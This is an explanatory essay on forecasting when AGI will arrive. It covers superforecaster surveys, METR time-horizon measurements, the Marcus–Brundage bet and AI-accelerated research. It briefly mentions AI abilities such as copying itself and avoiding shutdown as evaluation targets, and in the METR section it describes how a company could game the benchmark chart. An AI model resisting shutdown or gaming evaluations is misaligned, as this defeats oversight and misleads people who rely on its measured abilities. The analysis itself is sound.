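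The samples were also tiny, with seven or eight superforecasters and four to six experts for each question. One superforecaster was responsible for most of the 3.55% score for AI systems that shut people out of ordinary life. This person gave the event a 0.5% chance but said it would raise the probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10%. The event therefore accounted for half of the extinction risk they saw, which gave it a score of 25% of the maximum. The other seven superforecasters' scores averaged about 0.5%. McCaslin and colleagues kept the outlier because an unusual opinion in a small group might represent a real faction in a larger one. After they corrected for the number of comparisons, no two questions in the main survey had significantly different average scores.

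The ratings weren't stable either. For the questions about 2030, the superforecasters' quick and careful scores were almost uncorrelated (0.03). In the quick round, the same outlier gave the shut-out question only 1.8% of the maximum, and everyone gave the revenue question zero. The revenue question then came second among the 2030 questions in the careful round.

The rounds were two months apart and people had thought a good deal more in between, so some change was reasonable, but a nearly complete reshuffle of their answers suggests that they don't have settled views about what would change their minds. Answers to the later questions look more consistent, with a correlation of 0.99 between rounds, though one extreme opinion that stayed the same probably accounts for much of that.

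Conditional forecasts are hard to make. Many participants at first gave answers implying that extinction and the earlier event together were more likely than extinction alone, which is impossible. The survey flagged these errors and prompted participants to revise them. The institute later used Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), a series of ten questions open to anyone, to collect forecasts of extinction and four of the most informative events. These forecasts could eventually provide a larger sample.

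Some events are hard to interpret because people would react to them. The experts thought that extinction would be nearly twice as likely if AI systems shut many people out of ordinary life. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary wondered why, since such a scare might persuade governments to act. The institute cautioned against reading too much into a few experts' answers, and added that a group with many of the same members had lowered its estimate of catastrophe when asked about warnings that involved deaths or major damage. Similarly, a system that learned like a child would show that AGI was technically closer, but it might also frighten governments into restrictions that delayed it.

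### Why one event rarely ends a disagreement

The institute also uses a measure called the value of discrimination, because two forecasters can both learn a lot from the answer to a question and still disagree as much as before. It measures how much the answer should reduce their disagreement on average. The value can be negative, meaning that they should expect to disagree more once they know the answer.

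In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find questions that scored well on this measure through an adversarial collaboration, a joint project between people who disagree. It recruited eleven people worried about an existential catastrophe from AI and eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. Over eight weeks, they read, debated and proposed "cruxes", questions whose answers would change their estimates. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31.

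The sceptics' median probability of a catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants said the project's arguments weren't why they changed their forecasts. Both groups could summarise the other side's case well, so misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the remaining gap.

One of the best questions would close only about 5% of the disagreement on average, or 1.2 of the 22.7 percentage points between a typical pair. The worried participants mostly cared about progress in making AI safe, while the sceptics looked for lethal technologies or AI systems actually seeking power. Whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown, mattered to both groups, but progress in many other AI abilities and AI's near-term effects on the economy did not.

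That last result is less discouraging for forecasts of AGI than it sounds. The two groups already agreed that powerful AI would probably arrive this century, so there was little disagreement on that question for new AI abilities to settle. The worried group gave powerful AI by 2100 an 88% chance, and the sceptics gave it 90%. They disagreed mainly about how long AI would take to go far beyond human abilities and what would happen then. The median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

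The institute suggests that people who disagree a lot probably have no single question that would bring them together, since they would already disagree less if they had one. An important exception is when two forecasters agree about what an event would mean but disagree about whether it will happen. For example, an optimist might give AGI by 2035 a 60% chance while a pessimist gives it 10%. The optimist gives some milestone a 70% chance of happening by 2029, and the pessimist gives it 5%. If both would move to 80% after seeing the milestone, their disagreement disappears if it happens. If it doesn't, the optimist must drop to about 13% and the pessimist to about 6% to be consistent with their earlier forecasts. Either way, the gap between them shrinks from 50 percentage points to about 7 or less.

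Near-term milestones are more likely to help resolve disagreements about AGI's date than disagreements about extinction in 2100. Somebody who expects AGI in 2028 must expect remarkable advances before then that somebody who expects it in 2050 usually doesn't. Even so, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* predicts that experts will probably keep disagreeing until AGI arrives or clearly fails to. It advises governments to choose policies that would be worthwhile on any timeline instead of waiting for a consensus.

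### Choosing the right question

*CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) later tested whether language models can find informative questions. The researchers took 293 questions from the prediction market Polymarket and, for each one, asked eight models to name an event that would resolve within a given 30-day period and help predict the final answer. They then measured how much the question's market price changed when the event resolved.

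The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 0.016 bits per question. Picking a moment at random gave 0.007 bits, and picking the best moment in hindsight gave 0.129. Only three of the eight models did significantly better than chance. More capable models generally scored higher, so newer ones may do better.

One of the questions shows how much the exact wording of a milestone matters. After thieves stole jewels from the Louvre, traders bet on whether any of the jewels would be returned by the end of the year. One model's milestone was French police identifying or arresting a suspect, and another's was a suspect being arrested and charged. The market moved by 0.135 bits when police arrested two people. It moved by only 0.002 bits when formal charges followed four days later, because traders already knew most of what the charges revealed. A forecaster who chooses the sale of an adult-level AI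 system as a milestone could likewise learn little from it, if outsiders have already confirmed that the system works.

Dai and colleagues also point out that nobody can check a single milestone's value of information afterwards, because it depends on what people would have believed if the milestone was reached and if it wasn't, and only one of these happens. Researchers can check the average over many questions, but AGI can arrive only once.

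Asking a language model which uncertainties matter seems to be a bad way of finding them. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) had models forecast 59 basketball games and 15 Metaculus events many times each. They counted an issue as a crux if the repeated forecasts disagreed about it and a different answer might have changed the conclusion. They also asked models to predict the cruxes in advance. The predicted and actual cruxes matched each other less well than if the two lists had been combined and split at random.

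For the Metaculus events, the models that predicted the cruxes had only the question, while the forecasts drew on web searches, which could explain part of the failure. For the basketball games, these models had the same scouting reports as the forecasters and still did badly. Reber and colleagues got a fuller list by comparing where many finished forecasts differed. Someone choosing AGI milestones could likewise write several complete forecasts from different assumptions and compare them before deciding what to watch. People may be better than these models at identifying their own cruxes, but the superforecasters' changing scores give some reason to doubt it.

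## Tests that could settle whether AGI is near

A test result with a likelihood ratio of 9 would raise a forecaster's probability that AGI is near from 50% to 90%, but a sceptic who started at 2% would need a ratio of about 440 to reach 90%. Few tests come close to that ratio. Even if AI systems were certain to pass a test when AGI is near, a 1% chance of passing when it is far off would limit the ratio to 100, which would raise the sceptic's probability from 2% to 67%.

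A test is decisive only if AI systems would almost never pass it unless AGI were near. Many tests fail this requirement because systems can pass them by using shortcuts. Forecasters also have to agree beforehand on what counts as a pass and how it should change their forecasts, or whoever was wrong can reinterpret the result.

Agreeing on the wording of a test is harder than it sounds. In January 2026, an AI forecasting blogger gave AI systems about a 20% chance of writing a paper fit for a top mathematics journal that year. By August, AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions, and proof-checking software had verified the results. As Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026* (2026) recounts, the blogger announced that AI had beaten the forecast, and several readers objected that the agents couldn't explain their results well enough to write the paper alone. The forecast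 was about writing a paper, although the blogger had mostly been thinking of the mathematics.

A test can also come too late to be useful. *Five Hinge‑Questions That Decide Whether AGI Is Five Years Away or Twenty* proposes watching for a G7 country whose income per person grows by 6% a year for three years before general-purpose robots are common. Three years of such growth would be excellent evidence that AI was transforming the economy, but by then a forecast would no longer be needed.

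Some tests are informative mainly when AI systems fail them. If AGI can't be near unless AI systems have passed a certain test, failing it is strong evidence against near-term AGI, but passing it may be only weak evidence that AGI is near.

### Newman's indicators

Newman drew up his 2025 list of indicators by describing the fastest and slowest progress he could defend, then picking out the differences between them that the public could see. He thought the most important sign was how much AI speeds up AI research, but doubted that outsiders could observe it. If AGI were only a few years away, he expected major progress on many of the indicators in 2025 and on nearly all of them in 2026.

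The *Planned Obsolescence* forecasts and METR's latest evaluations are newer evidence that helps with the grading. The forecasts covered ordinary projects as well as mathematics. The evaluations, published on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), included tasks that require judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

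| Newman's indicator | Evidence by November 2026 | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning keeps improving | Several systems got perfect scores at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad | Met |
| The gains extend to questions without checkable answers | Models did poorly on METR's judgment tasks | Mostly unmet |
| AI leaves the chat window and finds what it needs for a messy task | Agents handle large coding projects, but nobody has documented one organising a wedding | Partly met |
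| AI makes fewer silly mistakes and is harder to trick | More reliable, but still brittle | Partly met |
| People widely use agents in open environments | Common in programming, much less clear elsewhere | Partly met |
| Users hand over longer and longer tasks | Real tasks are getting longer, but more slowly than benchmark tasks | Partly met |
| Adoption spreads beyond enthusiasts | Revenue has beaten forecasts, but AI doesn't yet adapt to a job as a new employee would | Partly met |
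| A larger model improves on many fronts, preferably by the end of 2025 | GPT-4.5 wasn't such a leap, though Anthropic's Mythos may have been one in 2026 | Late |
| Spending on data centres grows geometrically | It has kept rising steeply | Met |
| There is one breakthrough a year as important as reasoning models | Nothing made public has clearly matched them | Unmet |

The second and last rows matter most because they best separate Newman's two scenarios. Benchmark results keep improving in his slow scenario too, but only on self-contained tasks with right and wrong answers. He suspected that AGI would need breakthroughs in continuous learning and in finding and using information out in the world. Companies may have made such breakthroughs in secret, so "unmet" describes only what outsiders can see.

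Revenue is weaker evidence that AGI is near than it looks. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* puts OpenAI's annualised revenue at about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the $18 billion in the *AI 2027* scenario. But a company can earn that much by selling a tool that makes programmers faster but can't do the rest of their job.

In a later reply under *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, Newman wrote that events looked closer to his fast scenario than his slow one, but did not fully match it. He thought they resembled an awkward intermediate period he had described, in which AI is superhuman at well-defined mathematics and coding but still limited at jobs such as choosing what to research. He agreed with a reader that models still lacked taste and high-level judgment, and noted that their best mathematical results often involved no deep insight.

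A mixed record like this should barely change a forecast. Suppose that if AGI is near, there was a 50% chance that nearly all the indicators would be met by now, a 45% chance of a mixed record and a 5% chance of few successes. If AGI isn't near, those chances might be 10%, 50% and 40%. The likelihood ratios are then 5, 0.9 and about 0.13. A forecaster who initially gave near-term AGI a 20% chance would move to 56% if nearly all the indicators were met, 18% after a mixed record and 3% after few successes. The mixed record does at least rule out the last result, which would have counted most against near-term AGI.

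### Marcus's ten tasks

Gary Marcus has bet money on a more demanding list of tasks. He and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, set out ten tasks in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* in December 2024. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027.

- Four are things they might expect of an ordinary adult: following a new film, answering questions about a new novel, writing accurate short biographies and obituaries, and learning almost any new video game within hours.
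- Two need an expert: writing legal briefs without invented cases, and producing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description.
- Four would stretch the best people: Pulitzer-quality books, Oscar-quality screenplays, Nobel-quality discoveries, and converting written mathematical proofs into a form that software can check.

The two agree that eight successes would be strong evidence of general intelligence. If Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses, and if he wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. Those odds are fair only to someone who is about 91% sure that Brundage will win. They are weak evidence of Marcus's own beliefs, as the announcement points out, because he would profit on average even if he thought he had only a 10% chance of winning. In an early copy of Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*,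 54 forecasters gave Brundage a 17% chance of winning.

Only seven of the ten tasks can be done without prize-quality writing or science, so even if AI completes all seven, Brundage still needs it to produce at least one Pulitzer-quality book, Oscar-quality screenplay or Nobel-quality discovery. This requirement makes a loss much less informative, although it also makes a win more impressive. Brundage could lose even if a system outperformed nine in ten professionals in every office job, which is the Forecasting Research Institute's standard for AGI. Several readers of Marcus and Brundage complained that such tasks test for something beyond AGI.

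The judges haven't ruled on any task yet. Video games look within reach. According to *Planned Obsolescence*, a Claude model finished *Pokémon Red* in May 2026 after about 112,000 steps spread over months, and another finished *Pokémon FireRed* in June in about 50 hours of play. But in the harder card game *Slay the Spire 2*, agents with software built specially for it won six of ten runs at the lowest difficulty and none of 21 at a slightly higher one. The recent mathematical results make the proof-conversion task look achievable too. The book and the screenplay look much further off, since *Planned Obsolescence* still describes AI agents' writing as poor.

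Marcus expected slow progress at first. *2025 in AI predictions* records his forecast that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025.

The rules handle some problems well. The judges will ask whether a task is feasible with about a million dollars of computing and ten weeks of one person's work, so AI can pass even if no company has built a product for it. Tests that somebody has to attempt, such as Metaculus's, lack this advantage. The systems may be tailored somewhat, but Brundage can't use ten completely separate ones.

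The tests are weaker on repeatability. One reader noted that a system might, by luck, produce a single legal brief without an invented case. A later clarification of the proof task addresses this problem by requiring success on 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics. A system that converts 90% of proofs correctly would have only a 12% chance of passing, and it would need to get about 97% right to have an even chance. Applying the same rule to the legal briefs and the code would make a lucky pass very unlikely.

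### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's time horizon replaces a list of separate tasks with one number. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the task length, measured by how long human experts need, at which an AI agent should succeed with a given reliability. A 50% horizon of two hours means that the agent should succeed about half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours, however long the agent itself takes.

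METR's researchers introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They first timed people with relevant expertise on two existing sets of tasks, called RE-Bench and HCAST, and 66 new shorter ones. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains that METR then ran each model about eight times on every task and fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. In one common form it is

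P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

where t is the time the task takes a person, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%. If β were 1, a model with a 16-hour horizon would have an 88% chance on a four-hour task and a 12% chance on a 64-hour one. Its 80% horizon would be about six hours. A model can therefore have a long 50% horizon and still be too unreliable to leave alone with a day's work.

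The original paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and OpenAI's o3 had reached about 110 minutes. A later update found that it doubled about every three and a half months among newer models. According to *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, that raises yearly growth from about 3.3-fold to about tenfold. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that would take a person about a working week, and that the horizon now doubles every 3.6 months. At that pace, a 40-hour horizon in November 2026 would grow to a working month around July 2027 and a working year around July 2028.

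### Why long horizons are hard to trust

METR warned in 2026 that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. Only 19 of its software tasks would take a person more than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, solved 14 of those at least some of the time, but only four reliably. When a model can solve most of the hardest tasks, too few remain to show where its success would fall off, and solving one more can change the estimate a lot.

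METR's November update added much longer tasks, which should help. But paying experts to spend weeks on each one would be very expensive, and Newsroom America describes the task lengths as estimates. If METR's estimates were twice the true lengths, the horizon measured on those tasks would be about double what it should be.

*How to game the METR plot* raises a more basic objection to the original method. Once METR assumes a logistic curve, a new model that solves just one additional task is almost guaranteed to continue the straight line on the chart. METR tends to add only models it expects to advance the frontier. A company could therefore produce an impressive point by training on the few kinds of task that fill an important part of the range.

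This is a good reason not to read much into how closely the points fit a line, but a weaker reason to doubt that models have improved, because they now complete tasks that earlier models always failed. Another critic concluded that the chart should not change anyone's forecast. That would be right only if success on these tasks were equally likely whether AGI was near or far, which is hard to believe of a system that can do a week of an engineer's work.

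Naam accepts the measurements but objects to what people infer from them. Benchmark designers need tasks that a computer can mark as success or failure, so they tend to leave out messy ones. Models do worse on messy work, judging by his figures from inside OpenAI and METR's own judgment tasks. The horizon is good evidence about well-specified software work, but a forecaster should discount it heavily for everything else.

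### A forecast update promised in advance

Very few people say beforehand how the length of tasks AI can complete would change their forecast. One forum commenter did, using a hypothetical sample of the tasks that good software engineers do at work. If AI progressed slowly on them over the next three to five years and was still far behind, able to do only tasks of around two hours, for example, he would work out how many years the trend needed to reach 64-hour tasks and put his median for AGI at about three times that number.

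When he wrote, he thought AI was at about half an hour on such tasks and doubling every four months. At that rate, it would reach 64 hours after seven doublings, or 2.3 years. Three times that is seven years, his median at the time. If AI were instead at two hours and doubling once a year, it would need five more years to reach 64 hours, and his median would be 15 years away.

The rule is useful because anyone can check whether the commenter follows it. But he chose the multiplier of three by judgment, and the rule depends on choosing the right tasks. Using METR's reported figures of 40 hours and 3.6 months would put the median about seven months away, but it would misapply the rule, because he wanted tasks that resemble real engineering jobs as closely as possible. On Naam's evidence, time horizons on such tasks are much shorter and growing more slowly.

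### AI that does AI research

Newman doubted that outsiders could see how much AI speeds up AI research, but METR staff have since worked inside Anthropic, from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They interviewed employees and had access to data about training runs, computing power and the results of unreleased models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic's pace on well-defined tasks has about doubled compared with March 2024 to October 2025. METR thinks the true multiple could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. Anthropic's own benchmark index gives 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

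In September, Anthropic had reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, but that it hadn't seen a sustained doubling of its pace. Anthropic had used its own models to rate the work. The two reports conflict less than they seem to, because METR's estimate is very uncertain and includes newer models that Anthropic hadn't released. They also measure different things. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and gave no help with the rest, the whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast. AI would have to do half of the work instantly to double the pace. Since researchers told METR that they mainly use the models as assistants, much of the gain probably comes from people working faster.

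There are good reasons to be cautious about the doubling. The tasks in the index are easy to check, so it may overstate the improvement, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. In informal polls, staff estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, but METR treated these estimates as very weak evidence. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, saying the evidence could help competitors, so readers have to trust METR's judgment more than METR would like.

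The result still surprised informed people. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team hadn't expected substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems that then do the same.) Anyone who had expected as little as Greenblatt should change their forecast a good deal. Mowshowitz changed his only slightly, because he had already allowed for a speed-up.

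A doubled pace doesn't by itself show that progress will keep accelerating. In Newman's slow scenario, AI also doubles the speed of the people looking for breakthroughs, and AGI still doesn't arrive by 2035. Much depends on whether AI speeds up research faster than the remaining problems get harder. In an invented example, the first round of improvement takes 12 months, each round makes research 1.5 times as fast, and each new round needs 1.2 times as much work. The rounds then take 12, 9.6, 7.7 months and so on, and even an endless series would fit into five years. If the 1.5 and 1.2 were swapped, the rounds would take 12, 15 and almost 19 months, and progress would slow.

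Distinguishing these cases takes at least two measurements. If the pace doubles again in less time, without a matching increase in computing power, the feedback is strong. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, though it had changed its mind about the possible obstacles several times and wasn't confident. *Five Hinge‑Questions* suggests a simpler check of whether equally large training runs take a quarter of the time they took 18 months earlier. But a company could achieve that just by using more chips at once, as one reader objected.

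### Why a tenfold gain would move two people differently

Soon after Newman published his indicators, Greenblatt asked him about the possibility that by January 2027 AI would make an AI company's researchers as productive as if they worked ten times faster. Greenblatt gave this about a 20% chance. He thought Newman's list implied that reaching this milestone wouldn't much change Newman's estimate of the chance of AGI by 2030.

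Newman answered that it would. He thought AI could do that only if it could handle at least 90% of the researchers' work, including the parts that need taste and unwritten knowledge, and that such a system would already be close to AGI. Greenblatt thought a much more limited system might be enough if it was good at engineering, ran very fast and cost little. It could write code, monitor experiments and make them cheaper to run while people chose the direction.

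Invented numbers show how this affects the update. Newman might start with a 10% chance of AGI by 2030, and give the milestone a 50% chance if AGI is coming by then and a 2% chance if it isn't. The ratio of those chances is 25, so reaching the milestone would raise his forecast to 74%. Greenblatt might start at 30% and give the milestone chances of 45% and 9%, which make it about 20% likely overall. His ratio is 5, so his forecast would rise to 68%. Newman starts with the lower forecast but ends with the higher one, because he thought the milestone very unlikely without AGI by 2030.

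Another commenter, Thane, doubted that faster engineers would help much. He argued that most of the insight in AI research comes from large experiments, which depend on scarce computing power and the judgment of a few senior people. If companies were short of competent engineers, they could hire more. He thought AI well below AGI could at most double the speed of research.

The arithmetic partly supports him. If researchers spend half their time writing code and half waiting for computers, making the coding ten times faster raises their output by only about 80%. Greenblatt replied that they would change how they worked to wait less, and would shift effort to the kinds of research where AI helps most. If two lines of research were equally good and AI made one 30 times faster, a company could move everyone to the faster one.

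METR's estimate is right at Thane's limit. A well-supported measurement of three or four times the old pace, from systems that still fall short of AGI, would show that he was wrong about how research works and be stronger evidence of near-term AGI than the present doubling. The January 2027 milestone looks unlikely to be met, since the polls are the only sign of a tenfold gain and Anthropic's researchers still use AI mainly as an assistant.

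### Whether AI can form new ideas

Benson-Tilsen distrusts lists of tasks. When asked what would make him expect AGI sooner, he said any specific example could mislead, because a system might do the task without understanding anything. He wants to see AI reshape an idea when it learns new facts about it, notice which consequences matter, and carry an analogy into an unfamiliar subject. His clearest criterion is a model that creates new concepts about as often as a human scientist does, and just as good, in a field that needs them.

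He would be impressed by a model that had never seen any text about angular momentum but could answer questions about it after a few examples and some time to think. He rejected several easier versions of this test. A new mathematical definition wouldn't impress him much, because a short program can print thousands of them and a few will be useful by chance. He also wouldn't be much impressed by a model that worked out from examples that a list contained only red things smaller than a microwave oven, because that only combines two familiar ideas.

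The angular momentum test comes close to meeting the conditions for a decisive test. The model can't have memorised the answer, and the experimenters can fix the questions beforehand. But somebody would have to remove every trace of the concept from the training data, including the relevant mathematics, because one overlooked textbook could spoil the result. They would then have to pay to train a large model from scratch.

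One reader replied that AI may not need this ability, because powerful new concepts are rare and spread slowly, and a system that used existing ones skilfully might still improve itself to well beyond human level. Benson-Tilsen answered that he didn't think language models used existing concepts skilfully either, and that he was describing a sign of danger rather than a necessary step. Another reader pointed out that evolution produced human intelligence without any understanding, so engineers might also create intelligence by trial and error.

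Both replies are reasons not to be reassured if AI fails the test. Most accountants and lawyers never invent an important concept, so AI could outperform nearly all of them without passing. But neither makes a pass less impressive. The recent proofs are some progress towards his criterion, though software can check whether a proof is correct but not whether a new concept is worth having.

Thane held a similar view, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project pressed him for a test that AI would pass early enough to leave time to act. Thane first proposed that AI should invent a new field of science, but Kokotajlo objected that little time would be left by then. Thane eventually settled on a model that could solve ever harder research problems by thinking for longer, with hardly any extra human supervision, and that would gain much less from running many attempts in parallel. He excluded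 most mathematics benchmarks in advance because a model could pass them by generating proofs and checking each one until something worked.

### How close these tests come

Like the earlier tables, the next one starts from a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, as the Forecasting Research Institute defines it. Each event has to happen by the end of 2029, and the chances are judgments.

| Event | Chance if AGI comes by 2039 | Chance if it doesn't | Likelihood ratio | Forecast after seeing it |
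|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's 50% horizon reaches a working month | 90% | 65% | 1.4 | 26% |
| AI does the seven Marcus tasks that need no prize-quality work | 70% | 35% | 2 | 33% |
| AI completes month-long projects inside companies 80% of the time | 45% | 4.5% | 10 | 71% |
| An AI company's research runs at ten times its 2024–25 pace for a year | 30% | 1.5% | 20 | 83% |
| AI creates new scientific concepts as well and as often as scientists do | 30% | 1% | 30 | 88% |

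Reaching a month-long horizon would be weak evidence because the present trend gets there in 2027, so most forecasters should already expect it. Success on month-long projects inside companies would be much better evidence, because such projects make up much of what professionals do and nobody has simplified them for automatic grading. The ratio for research pace is no higher because a company might improve quickly at checkable tasks for a year and then run into the problems that METR's judgment tasks revealed.

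None of these tests would settle the matter for the forecaster who started at 2%, since even the last would raise that forecast only to 38%. A second success would help if it measured something different, and research that creates new concepts differs enough from routine company projects for success at both to be much stronger evidence than success at one. If the projects still had a ratio of 5 after a system had created new concepts, the same forecaster would reach 75%.
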